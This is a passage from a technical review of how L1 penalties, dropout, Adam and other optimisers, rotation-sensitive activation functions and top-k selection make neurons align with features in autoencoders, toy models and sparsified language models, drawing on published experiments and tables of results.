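The right-hand side has a maximum of 1.089, at a = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. The zero code is therefore optimal when λ exceeds 1.089/√p, or about 3.44 for p = 0.1. As λ increases, the best amplitude falls smoothly from 1 to 0.82 and then jumps to zero at this threshold.

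Codes at worse angles collapse at lower penalty weights because they incur a higher penalty. The next table gives the lowest loss on the axes and at the worst angle, 42 degrees, with the best amplitude for each.

| λ | Best amplitude on the axes | Loss on the axes | Loss at the worst angle | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.063 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
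| 2 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 1.60 | 0.39 |
| 2.56 | 0.88 | 1.53 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.77 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The gap peaks at λ ≈ 2.56, where the code at the worst angle collapses, and is zero once the code on the axes collapses too. Until then, the axes stay the best choice. For p = 0.1, the average absolute activation of a neuron with weight vector w is at least √p‖w‖, and the lengths of the weight vectors add up to at least the sum of the singular values of W, so no other tied weights do better than the axes, even if their directions aren't perpendicular.

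Training may not switch to the zero code at exactly λ = 3.44. A nonzero code remains a local minimum until λ ≈ 4.87, so a network that already has one can keep it past 3.44 if λ increases slowly. The zero code is a local minimum at every positive λ, because for small weights the penalty grows in proportion to the amplitude a, while the gain in reconstruction grows only like a². At λ = 1, aligned weights that start with an amplitude below about 0.08 shrink to zero, even though a good code exists. So if a layer collapses after training from very small weights, λ was not necessarily above the threshold.

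### What a given λ means

The value of λ has no meaning without the scale of the data. If we multiply all inputs by c and keep the same tied weights, the squared error grows by c² and the L1 penalty by c. The loss becomes

c² · (the old loss with λ/c in place of λ).

Multiplying the two sources by 10 makes λ = 1 act like λ = 0.1, and the code persists up to λ ≈ 34. For images, λ = 1 with pixel values from 0 to 255 corresponds to λ = 1/255 with values from 0 to 1.

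The definition of the error matters just as much. Some programs sum the squared error over the input coordinates, and others average it. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, averaging divides the error by 784, which has the same effect on the best weights as multiplying λ by 784. The collapse can therefore occur in one experiment but not in another that reports the same λ.

### A tested analogue: unequal L2 penalties

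Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, measured how slowly a weak preference acts. They use the L2 weight penalty of Kunin and colleagues, except that each neuron has its own penalty weight, λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. The direction of largest variance then belongs in the neuron with the smallest penalty weight, the next largest in the second neuron, and so on. They prove that if all the penalty weights are below the smallest of the k largest variances, every local minimum is a global one and assigns the top k principal directions to the neurons in this order, with only the signs undetermined.

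At the minimum, neuron i has squared amplitude νᵢ = 1 − λᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance along its direction. Rotating neurons i and j by an angle θ leaves the reconstruction unchanged and raises the penalty in proportion to

(λⱼ − λᵢ)(νᵢ − νⱼ) sin²θ.

The second factor arises only because the penalty has shrunk the two neurons by different amounts. If all the penalty weights fall tenfold, both factors do too, and the preference falls a hundredfold. For variances 9 and 1, the product of the two factors is 0.019 with penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.00019 with weights of 0.01 and 0.02. To first order, the unequal L2 penalties add the same amount to the loss for every rotation, because rotating perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 doesn't change their squared lengths. An L1 activity penalty does change with rotation to first order, so its alignment time grows like 1/λ, while that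 of the unequal L2 penalties grows like the inverse square of their overall size.

Bao and colleagues express the slowness as a condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature of the loss to the smallest at the minimum. The largest limits how big a learning rate is stable, and the smallest sets how slowly the last direction converges. Even with the best possible penalty weights, the condition number is at least

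2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²) · S / (σ₁²σₖ²),

where S is the sum of σᵢ² − σₖ² over the neurons from 2 to k − 1. If ten neurons have variances 10, 9, …, 1, this is about 583. For twenty neurons with variances 20, 19, …, 1, it is about 6,170. The penalty weights that are best near the minimum aren't a cure either, because they greatly slowed the early part of training in an experiment on handwritten digits.

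In Bao and colleagues' main experiment on the digits, with 20 hidden neurons, the networks quickly found the space of the top principal directions. The unequal L2 penalties then took much longer to align single neurons with those directions, and equal penalties never did. On artificial data with 1,000 input dimensions, they varied the hidden layer from 2 to 500 neurons and counted the passes through the data until the average squared cosine between each principal direction and its closest decoder column reached 0.7. Adam, which rescales each weight separately, sped up the penalised networks, but those with large hidden layers still hadn't reached 0.7 after 50,000 passes. Bamler and Mandt found that such rescaling didn't speed up the slow phase in their models of data that change over time, because a rotation changes many weights together.

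Bao and colleagues also found a remedy, the rotation augmented gradient. At every step, it adds a small rotation of the hidden layer to the ordinary gradient of the reconstruction error. The correlation between each pair of neurons determines how far that pair turns, and the decoder turns to match, so for small steps the added rotation doesn't change the reconstruction. Near the solution, the correlations shrink at a rate set by the smallest difference between the neurons' variances, and this rate doesn't depend on a penalty weight. In the experiments, this method aligned the neurons much faster than the penalties did, so the slow alignment came from the weak penalties and not from linear autoencoders themselves.

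Training with a small L1 activity penalty also has two stages, and the code may still be rotating after the training loss has flattened. The condition number applies only to smooth minima, such as the one for Gaussian data. The update rule doesn't work for the two sparse sources because it uses only their correlations, which are zero at every rotation. The penalty would instead need its own, larger step size along rotations. This is close to the method of Bamler and Mandt, who alternate ordinary gradient steps with steps that only rotate, and report convergence that is orders of magnitude faster. Neurons also collapse differently under the two penalties. Under an L2 penalty, a neuron's amplitude √(1 − λᵢ/σᵢ²) falls continuously to zero, whereas under the L1 penalty it jumps from 0.82 to zero.

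Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026) tested L1 more directly in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*. They trained linear autoencoders in which the L1 penalty weight on neuron k was proportional to k, and compared them with Bao and colleagues' L2 version and with a method that makes the first m neurons reconstruct the data for every m. On artificial data and images of clothing, only the last method stayed closely aligned with the principal directions for most m. This is weak evidence against L1 because their L1 loss doesn't penalize or constrain the decoder, so the rescaling loophole from the previous section remains. The principal directions are also the wrong target if the images have sparse sources that point in other directions.

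## Small trained networks in which a penalty or mask picks the axes

Training a small network with tied weights avoids the rescaling loophole and shows directly whether an L1 penalty aligns features with neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) uses such a network to study polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation for these neurons is that the network has more features than neurons. Lecomte and colleagues found that they can also appear when neurons outnumber features, because the penalty drives each feature onto a single neuron and chance sometimes puts two features on the same one. The derivation below follows their earlier forum post, *Incidental polysemanticity*.

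### One feature at a time

The network has n features and m hidden neurons, with m at least n. Each input has exactly one feature switched on, with value 1. If it is feature i, the hidden vector is row i of the weight matrix W, written Wᵢ. The decoder uses the same weights, and a ReLU acts on the output but not on the hidden layer. There are no biases. Apart from the ReLU and the unusual data, this is the same kind of network as in Reconstruction ICA. The loss is the sum over all features i of

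(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁,

where j runs over the other features. The first term favours weight vectors of length 1. The second penalises pairs of features whose weight vectors have a positive inner product, while negative inner products cost nothing because the output ReLU removes them. Both terms depend only on lengths and inner products, so rotating the hidden layer changes neither. Only the L1 penalty depends on the neuron axes.

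### Why one weight wins

Early in training the overlaps between features matter little, so consider one feature alone. Under gradient descent, the absolute value w of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ,

after absorbing a factor of 4 into λ and the unit of time. The first part makes a weight grow in proportion to its size. The second pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength. A weight therefore grows if it exceeds the threshold

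θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

and shrinks if it is smaller. With λ = 0.1 and weights (0.6, 0.5, 0.3), the squared length is 0.7 and θ is 0.33, so the first two weights grow and the third shrinks.

The length of Wᵢ soon settles just below 1, where growth and shrinkage balance. At that point 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² is about λ‖Wᵢ‖₁/‖Wᵢ‖², and substituting this into the threshold gives

θ ≈ ‖Wᵢ‖²/‖Wᵢ‖₁.

This is an average of the absolute weights in which larger weights count for more. Unless all the surviving weights are equal, some are below this average and die out, which raises the average for the rest. The penalty coefficient λ has cancelled, so it affects how fast weights die out but hardly affects which ones do. The gap between any two surviving weights keeps growing, so no weight overtakes another. If we ignore overlaps between features, the neuron with the largest starting weight is the one that survives.

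The number of survivors follows from adding up the rates. Let ℓ be the L1 norm of Wᵢ and m′ the number of nonzero weights. Then

dℓ/dt ≈ λ(ℓ² − m′).

For Gaussian starting weights, ℓ²/m′ starts at about 0.64 and falls only to about 0.5 while many weights remain. The right-hand side is therefore roughly a negative constant times λℓ², so ℓ falls as 1/(λt) and the number of surviving weights as 1/(λt)². That number stays near m until t is about 1/(λ√m) and reaches 1 when t is of order 1/λ, so alignment time scales as 1/λ, as it did for two sources.

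To check the theory, the team simulated a single feature with 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001. With the unknown constants set to 1, the simple formula predicts that the decline starts at t ≈ 316 and that about 100 weights are still nonzero at t = 10,000. Solving the equations above for Gaussian starting weights gives 100 nonzero weights at t ≈ 16,000, so the simple formula's estimate of that time is within a factor of two.

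The last weight stops where w(1 − w²) = λ, at about 1 − λ/2. In the full training runs, all weights ended at zero or close to 1 or −1. A typical initial weight is about 1/√m, and if λ is much larger than that at the start of training, every weight shrinks to zero before any can grow toward 1 or −1.

### Two features on one neuron

Suppose feature 1 has the weights (1, 0) and feature 2 has (−1, 0). The first neuron's activation is then 1 for feature 1 and −1 for feature 2, and the output ReLU separates them. The loss is the same as if feature 2 had its own neuron, with weights (0, 1). The L1 penalty therefore favors solutions in which each feature uses only one neuron, but it doesn't discourage two features from sharing the same neuron.

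If the two features reach the same neuron with the same sign, they interfere. Each weight shrinks at a relative rate proportional to the square of the other, so the smaller one shrinks faster and usually falls to zero. Another neuron then has to represent that feature. The forum post calls this a malign collision, and it calls the harmless kind, in which the signs are opposite, a benign collision.

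This gives a simple prediction for the number of shared neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The largest weights of a given pair fall on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and they have opposite signs half the time. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

n²/(4m).

With n = 256 features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons, n²/(4m), is 64 for a layer of m = 256 neurons, 16 for 1,024 and 4 for 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks over this range and found that the number fell in proportion to 1/m, with a constant close to the predicted ¼. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient remedy, since the expected number falls below one only when m exceeds n²/4, or 16,384 neurons for 256 features.

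*Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continuing training, though the team had not tested this remedy. If noise alone determined which copy represented each feature, two features would end up on different copies about half the time, so one might have to repeat the procedure.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a neuron with mixed responses doesn't show that its layer holds more features than neurons. Showing that requires recovering more features from the layer than it has neurons.

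### What if features occur together?

A reader of the forum post objected that the result probably depends on the data, in which no two features are ever on at once. The reader expected far fewer shared neurons, perhaps none after long enough training, if features switched on independently. Sharing would then increase the error, because when two features that share a neuron are both on, their activations of 1 and −1 cancel and the network outputs zero for both. If each feature is on in 10% of inputs, both are on in 1% of them, which adds about 0.02 to the expected squared error per shared neuron.

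Longer training might not remove the sharing, though. Suppose one of the two features puts a small weight ε on an unused neuron, whose other weights are all zero. Flipping the sign of that neuron's weights changes nothing, so the reconstruction error can only change in proportion to ε², while the L1 penalty rises in proportion to ε. For any λ above zero, the move therefore raises the loss at first, even if the loss would be lower once the feature had moved completely. I expect features that occur together to reduce sharing mainly earlier in training, while each is still spread over many neurons.

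The authors replied that the assumption is fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that it would be worth testing.

The reader also asked why the L1 penalty was needed, since sharing a neuron has no downside with or without it. The authors replied, and the reader accepted, that without the penalty every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature, but the hidden space would be rotationally symmetric. The number of features on one neuron would then mean little, because a rotation changes it. Only the angles between the features' weight vectors would matter.

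The angles between weight vectors show that the L1 penalty does more here than choose a rotation. With 4,096 neurons, two random unit weight vectors start almost perpendicular, with an inner product of around 0.016 in magnitude. The rest of the loss doesn't reward opposite directions over perpendicular ones, but the penalty drives about four pairs to an inner product close to −1, which no rotation of perpendicular vectors could produce.

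*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) varied the strength of an L1 penalty on activations in small networks. Too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons, and too strong a penalty hurt performance on the task. A network with negative initial biases and no penalty reached a lower loss than the best penalised network and had comparably few polysemantic neurons.

### Dropout can push features off the axes or onto them

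Dropout sets each hidden activation to zero at random with probability r during training. Like top-k selection, it masks neurons, but it ignores the size of their activations. A machine learning practitioner added dropout to a similar toy model, with tied weights, a ReLU on the output only, and many more features than neurons. All the features were equally important, so the direction of the longest weight vector could be used to measure the code's orientation.

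In networks with two neurons and no dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle. When each feature was on in 20% of inputs, low dropout rates pushed the directions away from the axes, while rates above about 50% pulled them onto the axes. In larger hidden layers, the directions also aligned with the axes at high dropout rates. When features were on more often, the effect became much weaker or disappeared, and the experimenter could not explain why.

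The networks without dropout showed no preferred direction, so the rest of the training procedure can't have caused the alignment by itself. The reversal differs from the effect of the L1 penalty in the two-source example, where a larger λ strengthened the preference for the axes until the code collapsed.

The direction of dropout's effect is hard to guess because rotating a vector doesn't change the average squared length that dropout removes from it. At r = 0.5, this is 12.5 for both (5, 0) and (3, 4). In a linear autoencoder with perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, the expected error is the same at every rotation, so dropout has no preferred basis there even though the mask acts on single neurons.

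The output ReLU changes this. Suppose a network has two neurons, no biases and two features with perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, and only one feature is on at a time. With the best length for each position, the expected squared error at dropout rate r is r when the vectors lie on the axes and 3r/(4 − r) when they lie at 45 degrees. The error at 45 degrees is lower for every r between 0 and 1. If two more features point in the opposite directions, the error is r in both positions. Neither case favours the axes, so the alignment at high dropout rates must depend on something else, such as biases, further features or inputs with several features on.

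### Optimisers that favour the axes

An experiment on an L1 penalty also needs an optimiser that doesn't itself favour the axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimiser rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights and the loss function rotates the whole training path. Stochastic gradient descent has this property because the gradient of the rotated loss is the rotated gradient, so every step rotates too.

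On its first step, Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, which leaves little more than the sign. For a gradient of (5, 0), Adam changes only the first weight, by the learning rate η. If that gradient is rotated to (3, 4), Adam changes both weights by η. The update is then 1.41 times as long, and it points along the diagonal instead of along the gradient.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that Adam is still symmetric under signed permutations, which are exactly the symmetries that an L1 penalty preserves. So if a network trained with both ends up aligned with its neurons, we can't tell from the symmetry of the result whether Adam or the penalty caused the alignment.

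Singh sorts common optimisers by whether they preserve the rotational symmetry of a hidden layer between two weight matrices. Gradient descent preserves it, with or without momentum, as do Muon and Shampoo, which treat each weight matrix as a whole. RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor break it. A version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights preserves it, so adaptive step sizes break the symmetry only when they differ between coordinates.

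Singh trained pairs of transformers that started out computing the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head. Gradient descent kept the two equivalent up to rounding-level differences. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores were 56% apart. When Singh fitted matrices to four hyperspectral images, lowering the learning rate shrank the gap between Adam's solutions and those of gradient descent only up to a point. These tests show that Adam's result depends on the coordinates, but they don't measure whether neurons line up with features.

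Caples found that replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent removed the privileged basis from a transformer's residual stream. This supports the explanation that Elhage and colleagues had reached by elimination, that Adam creates the basis. The switch probably has to happen at the start of training. Caples expects a basis created by Adam to persist after a later switch, because gradient descent does nothing to counteract an existing alignment.

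The starting weights matter for the same reason. Independent Gaussian weights with equal variance have no preferred direction, but weights drawn uniformly from an interval fill a cube whose corners point along the diagonals.

### A control that differs only in symmetry

Bird's *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* meets these requirements for activation functions. It compares ordinary tanh, which acts on each neuron separately, with an isotropic version that acts on the length of the whole vector:

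f(h) = tanh(‖h‖) · h/‖h‖.

Ordinary tanh and the isotropic version agree exactly on the neuron axes and differ elsewhere. For example, ordinary tanh turns (3, 4) into about (0.995, 0.999), which is close to the diagonal, while the isotropic version gives about (0.6, 0.8) and keeps the direction. Rotating the input to the isotropic function rotates its output in the same way.

Bird trained autoencoders on small colour images, using gradient descent with momentum and Gaussian starting weights. In the main comparison, five networks used each activation function and were otherwise identical, with a layer of 18 neurons. He measured this layer before the activation function was applied, so any difference had to come from the trained weights and not directly from the function.

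With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the neuron axes or diagonally between them, while with the isotropic version they stayed spread out. Bird counted the activations close to a plane through two neuron axes, summed over all such planes. The total rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with the isotropic version. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, differed in a similar way from its own isotropic version.

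Bird judged the shapes mainly from density plots. Adding up many planes that share the same axes can exaggerate small fluctuations along those axes. Random data with no preferred direction sometimes produced faint clusters on the axes, but they were much weaker than the beams. Some deeper isotropic networks also formed clusters, though generally not along the neuron axes. Data can therefore produce clusters without a privileged basis, so the comparison has to take the clusters' directions into account.

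Bird tests only activation functions, and there may be no published equivalent test for activity penalties. The unsquared L2 norm would be a natural control for L1 because the two norms agree on the neuron axes, as Bird's two functions do, but only L1 changes when the hidden vector rotates.

In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, this control would pull on each weight by λw/‖Wᵢ‖, in proportion to its size, so it would not favour one neuron over another. With Gaussian starting weights and plain gradient descent, symmetry guarantees that no basis is favoured on average, whatever the value of λ. The comparison would be more informative in larger networks trained on real data, where other parts of the network may also favour the axes. One could then apply the L1 penalty to Oh instead of h, for a fixed random rotation O. The features should line up with the rotated axes if the penalty causes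 the alignment, and with the neurons if Adam does.

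## Language models: top-k in rotated coordinates and top-k during training

Researchers can train the same layer of a small network several times and see which axes its features align with. Few can afford to do that with a language model of several billion weights, but they can take a trained model, rotate its activations, keep the k largest and measure how much worse it predicts text.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this test in *LaRoSA* while trying to make language models faster. Each activation multiplies one column of the next weight matrix, so a computer can skip that column if the activation is zero. Most current language models rarely produce exact zeros, so Liu and colleagues created them by top-k selection by magnitude, without retraining the model.

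### How the weights absorb a rotation

Each transformer layer has an attention block and an MLP block, which both read from the residual stream and add their output to it. We compensate for rotating the stream from h to Oh by left-multiplying every matrix that adds to it by O and replacing every matrix V that reads from it with VOᵀ.

One more operation, RMSNorm, lies between the stream and each block. It divides h by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the length of h, so a rotation leaves the divisor unchanged. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. This step depends on the choice of coordinates, but we can fold these numbers into V before rotating. The dense model, which drops no activations, then gives the same outputs as before, apart from rounding.

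With a selection step T, the block computes VOᵀT(Oh). If T kept every coordinate, Oᵀ and O would cancel and leave Vh. The geometric proof showed that top-k commutes only with signed permutations, so any other rotation generally changes the result. Any difference in loss between two rotations therefore comes from the selection.

Liu and colleagues chose their rotations by running 16 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and computing the principal directions of its activations. They tried one rotation for the whole model, one per layer and one per block. A single rotation adds no computation. But if neighbouring layers use different rotations O₁ and O₂, an extra matrix O₂O₁ᵀ must convert the stream from the first basis to the second. With one rotation per layer, this adds about 6% to the computation in LLaMA3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

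### Perplexity in four bases

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always split its probability equally among six candidates for the next token, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 6. The dense LLaMA3-8B has a perplexity of 6.13, and the older LLaMA2-7B has 5.47. The table shows how perplexity changes when top-k sets 25%, 50% or 60% of the activations to zero.

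| Basis | LLaMA3-8B, 25% | LLaMA3-8B, 50% | LLaMA3-8B, 60% | LLaMA2-7B, 25% | LLaMA2-7B, 50% | LLaMA2-7B, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 6.29 | 7.71 | 9.39 | 5.53 | 6.02 | 6.91 |
| One rotation for all layers | 6.35 | 7.76 | 9.43 | 5.64 | 6.03 | 6.92 |
| One rotation per layer | 6.23 | 7.22 | 8.57 | 5.51 | 5.87 | 6.40 |
| One rotation per block | 6.23 | 7.21 | 8.56 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.40 |

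At 50% sparsity, selection raises the perplexity of LLaMA3-8B by 1.58 in the original coordinates and by 1.09 with a rotation per layer, so the rotation reduces the increase by about 30%. The shared rotation is slightly worse than no rotation in all six columns, so a rotation has to suit the layer to help.

The experiment rotates only some of the vectors that lose entries. Top-k also drops entries from the inputs to the attention block's output matrix and the MLP's last matrix, which stay unrotated because the weights there can't absorb a rotation. In the MLP, for example, the model multiplies two vectors entry by entry just before the last matrix. In LLaMA2-7B at 50% overall sparsity, top-k drops 45% and 40% of the entries in the two rotated vectors but 65% and 57.5% in the two unrotated ones, so much of the remaining damage may come from the unrotated vectors.

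The size of the gain at 60% is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of 8.86 instead of 9.39 for the unrotated LLaMA3-8B, with sparsity divided the same way among the four vectors. With that figure, the rotation would improve perplexity by 0.29 instead of 0.82.

### Why the error formula can't choose a rotation

Liu and colleagues also calculate the error that top-k should cause. They assume that the rotated activations are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and likewise the weights. If top-k keeps k of D entries, the relative error in the output is

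√(1 − k/D − 2tφ(t)),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and t is the threshold that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds in absolute value with probability k/D. Keeping half of the entries gives an error of about 27%, and keeping 40% gives about 36%.

This formula depends only on k/D, so it predicts the same error for every rotation. That follows from the assumption, since rotating such activations doesn't change their distribution. The formula therefore can't explain why one rotation per layer works better than a shared one.

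The argument for the Gaussian assumption is that each rotated activation is a weighted sum of many original ones, and such sums tend to be Gaussian. But if the original activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian, rotating them should make top-k worse. Keeping the half with the largest magnitudes loses 7.1% of the total squared size for Gaussian values, but only 3.3% for values from the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution.

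Principal directions more likely help because their variances are unequal, a case the formula excludes. For two independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 9 and 1, top-1 selection gives an average squared error of 0.73 on the principal axes and 3.09 after a 45-degree rotation. As with the L1 penalty, the principal axes are the best choice for such data.

### The best basis also depends on the next weights

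Even when the activations are concentrated on a few axes, dropping the other entries can change the output a lot if the next layer gives them large weights. Dropping entry i of h changes the output by |hᵢ| times the length of column i of V. An entry of 3 with a column of length 1 contributes 3, while an entry of 1 with a column of length 10 contributes 10. Ordinary top-1 selection would keep the first entry because its activation is larger, even though the second contributes more to the output.

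*RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses rotations that account for both factors. It adds the covariance matrices of a layer's activations to the matching matrices VᵀV of the weights applied to them, and uses the eigenvectors of the sum as axes. It tunes the proportions in this sum on the sparsified model itself, which gives its rotation an advantage over plain principal directions.

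In Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity, the mean squared error in the outputs of the affected matrices was 2.11% in the original coordinates, 1.33% with principal directions and 0.70% with the weight-aware rotation. These errors measure the effect of the basis more directly than perplexity does, because they cover only the matrices whose inputs the method rotates.

But a smaller error in each matrix doesn't guarantee a better model. The next table gives average accuracy on 11 benchmarks, in percent. The dense model scores 63.87. Weight-aware top-k ranks entries by |hᵢ| times the length of the corresponding column.

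| Selection and basis | 40% sparsity | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, original coordinates | 58.81 | 52.44 | 41.28 |
| Top-k, principal directions | 58.55 | 53.21 | 39.40 |
| Weight-aware top-k, original coordinates | 58.75 | 52.97 | 42.57 |
| Weight-aware top-k, principal directions | 58.69 | 52.63 | 37.60 |
| Weight-aware top-k, weight-aware rotation | 59.47 | 54.34 | 44.92 |
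| Top-k, original coordinates, shifted origin | 61.87 | 58.59 | 51.79 |

Top-k along principal directions does better than ordinary top-k at 50% sparsity but worse at 60%. The weight-aware rotation gives the best result of the five unshifted versions at every level, but its gain is small compared with that of the last row, where Song and colleagues subtract each neuron's median from its activation inside the MLP before selecting, then correct the output. Selection by magnitude depends on where zero is as well as on the axes, and in this model moving zero helped more than any of the rotations.

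Comparisons between complete methods are harder to interpret because the methods differ in several ways at once. TEAL, a common baseline, works in the original coordinates and drops every activation below a fixed threshold, so the number of dropped entries varies from token to token. Liu and colleagues found LaRoSA more accurate than TEAL. On seven tasks, LLaMA3-8B at 50% sparsity scored 67.19% with LaRoSA and 64.92% with TEAL. When Song and colleagues ran both methods on five models at three levels of sparsity, LaRoSA was less accurate in all 15 cases. They had changed how LaRoSA divides sparsity among the matrices and computed its rotations at lower numerical precision. TEAL also dropped slightly fewer activations than its target on average.

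Results for WINA, another rotated method, also differ between models. *TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) compared it with TEAL at 70% sparsity. WINA's perplexity was much lower than TEAL's on Llama-2-7B (10.72 against 15.85) but higher on Llama-3-8B (27.78 against 24.09). The basis may not be responsible for either difference, because WINA also uses weight-aware top-k where TEAL uses a threshold.

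Top-k and quantisation call for different rotations of the same model. Top-k does better when large values stay concentrated in a few coordinates, whereas quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision, works badly when a few activations are extremely large. Liu and colleagues mention QuaRot, a quantisation method that applies a random rotation to spread such values over all the coordinates.

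### The original coordinates are not a random basis

A language model's original coordinates may suit top-k better than randomly rotated ones, even if nobody trained the model to be sparse. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual streams of 12 language models. They matched each neuron in one model to the most correlated neuron in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original coordinates scored higher in all 12 comparisons. A rotation optimised for this matching did much better than either.

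de Varda and colleagues also found that linear classifiers and regressions could read linguistic properties from fewer neurons in the original coordinates than after a random rotation. In a family of models with saved training checkpoints, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero at the start and grew during training. They suggest Adam as one possible cause, as Elhage and colleagues did.

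None of this involved top-k, but it affects how to read Liu and colleagues' results. They compared principal directions with coordinates that training had probably already made somewhat special. Adding a random rotation as a third case would show how much of the original basis's performance comes from that earlier alignment.

### Removing neurons permanently

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing the same neurons for every input. This amounts to a fixed mask, so rotations that mix kept and removed neurons still affect the result.

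In most networks, the activation function prevents the weights from absorbing a rotation. In *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, Ning and Rangaraju (2025) designed an activation function that lets them. It splits the hidden vector into two parts, u and v, and multiplies each part by a factor that depends only on the lengths of u and v. Rotations within either part commute with this function. A single factor for the whole vector would allow every rotation, as Bird's isotropic tanh does, but the output would be a multiple of the input. Making such a layer wider than the one before it would therefore gain nothing, apart from one dimension that a bias can add.

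Ning and Rangaraju trained VGG-16, an image network, with this function on small colour images. They then pruned it once in the original coordinates and once after rotating each part to its principal directions. Before pruning, both versions give the same outputs and have an accuracy of 89.97%. After half of the parameters were removed, accuracy was 58.41% in the original coordinates and 88.99% in the rotated ones. After 70% were removed, accuracy was 10.00% in the original coordinates, the rate expected from guessing, and 85.09% in the rotated ones.

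Further training closed most of this gap, with accuracies of 85.65% and 88.24% at 70% pruning. An ordinary ReLU network, pruned in its own coordinates and retrained, reached 92.32%. The special activation function therefore lowers accuracy more than the rotation raises it here, although Ning and Rangaraju did little to optimise the function. The result before retraining is still clear evidence that, in this one network, the damage from removing neurons depends on the basis.

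### Training a language model with top-k

A model trained with top-k can adapt its features to the neuron axes. Takahashi and colleagues trained Llama-style models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They kept only the 64 highest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations at the end of every layer except the last two.

Training introduces sparsity gradually. Let f be a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU. The layer maps each selected activation hᵢ to f(hᵢ) and every other activation to αf(hᵢ), where α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 4,000 of 20,000 training steps. Makhzani and Frey had instead lowered k during training. If f left every activation unchanged, the layer would have full rotational symmetry at α = 1, but only ordinary permutations would commute with it at any smaller α.

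To measure how specialised a neuron is, Takahashi and colleagues calculate what share p_d of its total activation falls on each token d in the vocabulary. The neuron's token entropy is

−Σ p_d log p_d,

which is low if a few tokens account for most of the activation. In ordinary models with 24 layers, the average was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the top-k models it stayed between 6 and 7 in all the sparse layers, and was lower in the wider model. It rose sharply in the last two layers, which Takahashi and colleagues had left dense.

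That rise makes it unlikely that the optimiser alone produced the specialised neurons, since the same optimiser trained every layer. The comparison with ordinary models is less secure because the formula requires non-negative shares, and activations in an ordinary residual stream can be negative.

Single neurons also kept the same role across layers. Early in training, coordinate 894 responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. Adding a constant to this coordinate in layer 22 changed a story that began "Once upon a time" into one about a power plant and its engines. Repeating the experiment with random directions would show whether the neuron axis is special in this respect.

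### What the sparsity costs

The table compares the 24-layer models. The last four rows give accuracy in percent.

| Test | Width 1,024, dense | Width 1,024, top-k | Width 2,048, dense | Width 2,048, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| WikiText perplexity | 15.99 | 25.93 | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 31.61 | 33.32 | 38.81 | 35.11 |
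| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.27 | 30.51 | 64.06 | 32.62 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 32.11 | 25.95 | 37.49 | 27.90 |
| WinoGrande (resolving a pronoun) | 48.93 | 49.57 | 53.20 | 52.33 |

Takahashi and colleagues' results show that top-k materially degrades performance, although they conclude that it "does not materially degrade language-model performance" and describe the losses on ARC as small for the narrower model. Accuracy on ARC-Easy falls by 26 points in the narrower model and 31 in the wider one, to not far above the 25% or so expected from guessing. Accuracy on HellaSwag also falls almost to that level. WinoGrande is little help in comparing the models, because all four score within four points of the 50% expected from guessing. The top-k model needs twice the width to match the dense one on validation perplexity.

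### Separating top-k from its companions

These models can't show how much top-k itself contributes to specialised neurons. The ordinary models and the last two layers of the top-k models lack both f and top-k at the end of each layer. A function like ReLU breaks the rotational symmetry from the first training step, when α is still 1 and selection has no effect. Takahashi and colleagues trained every model with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also favours the neuron axes.

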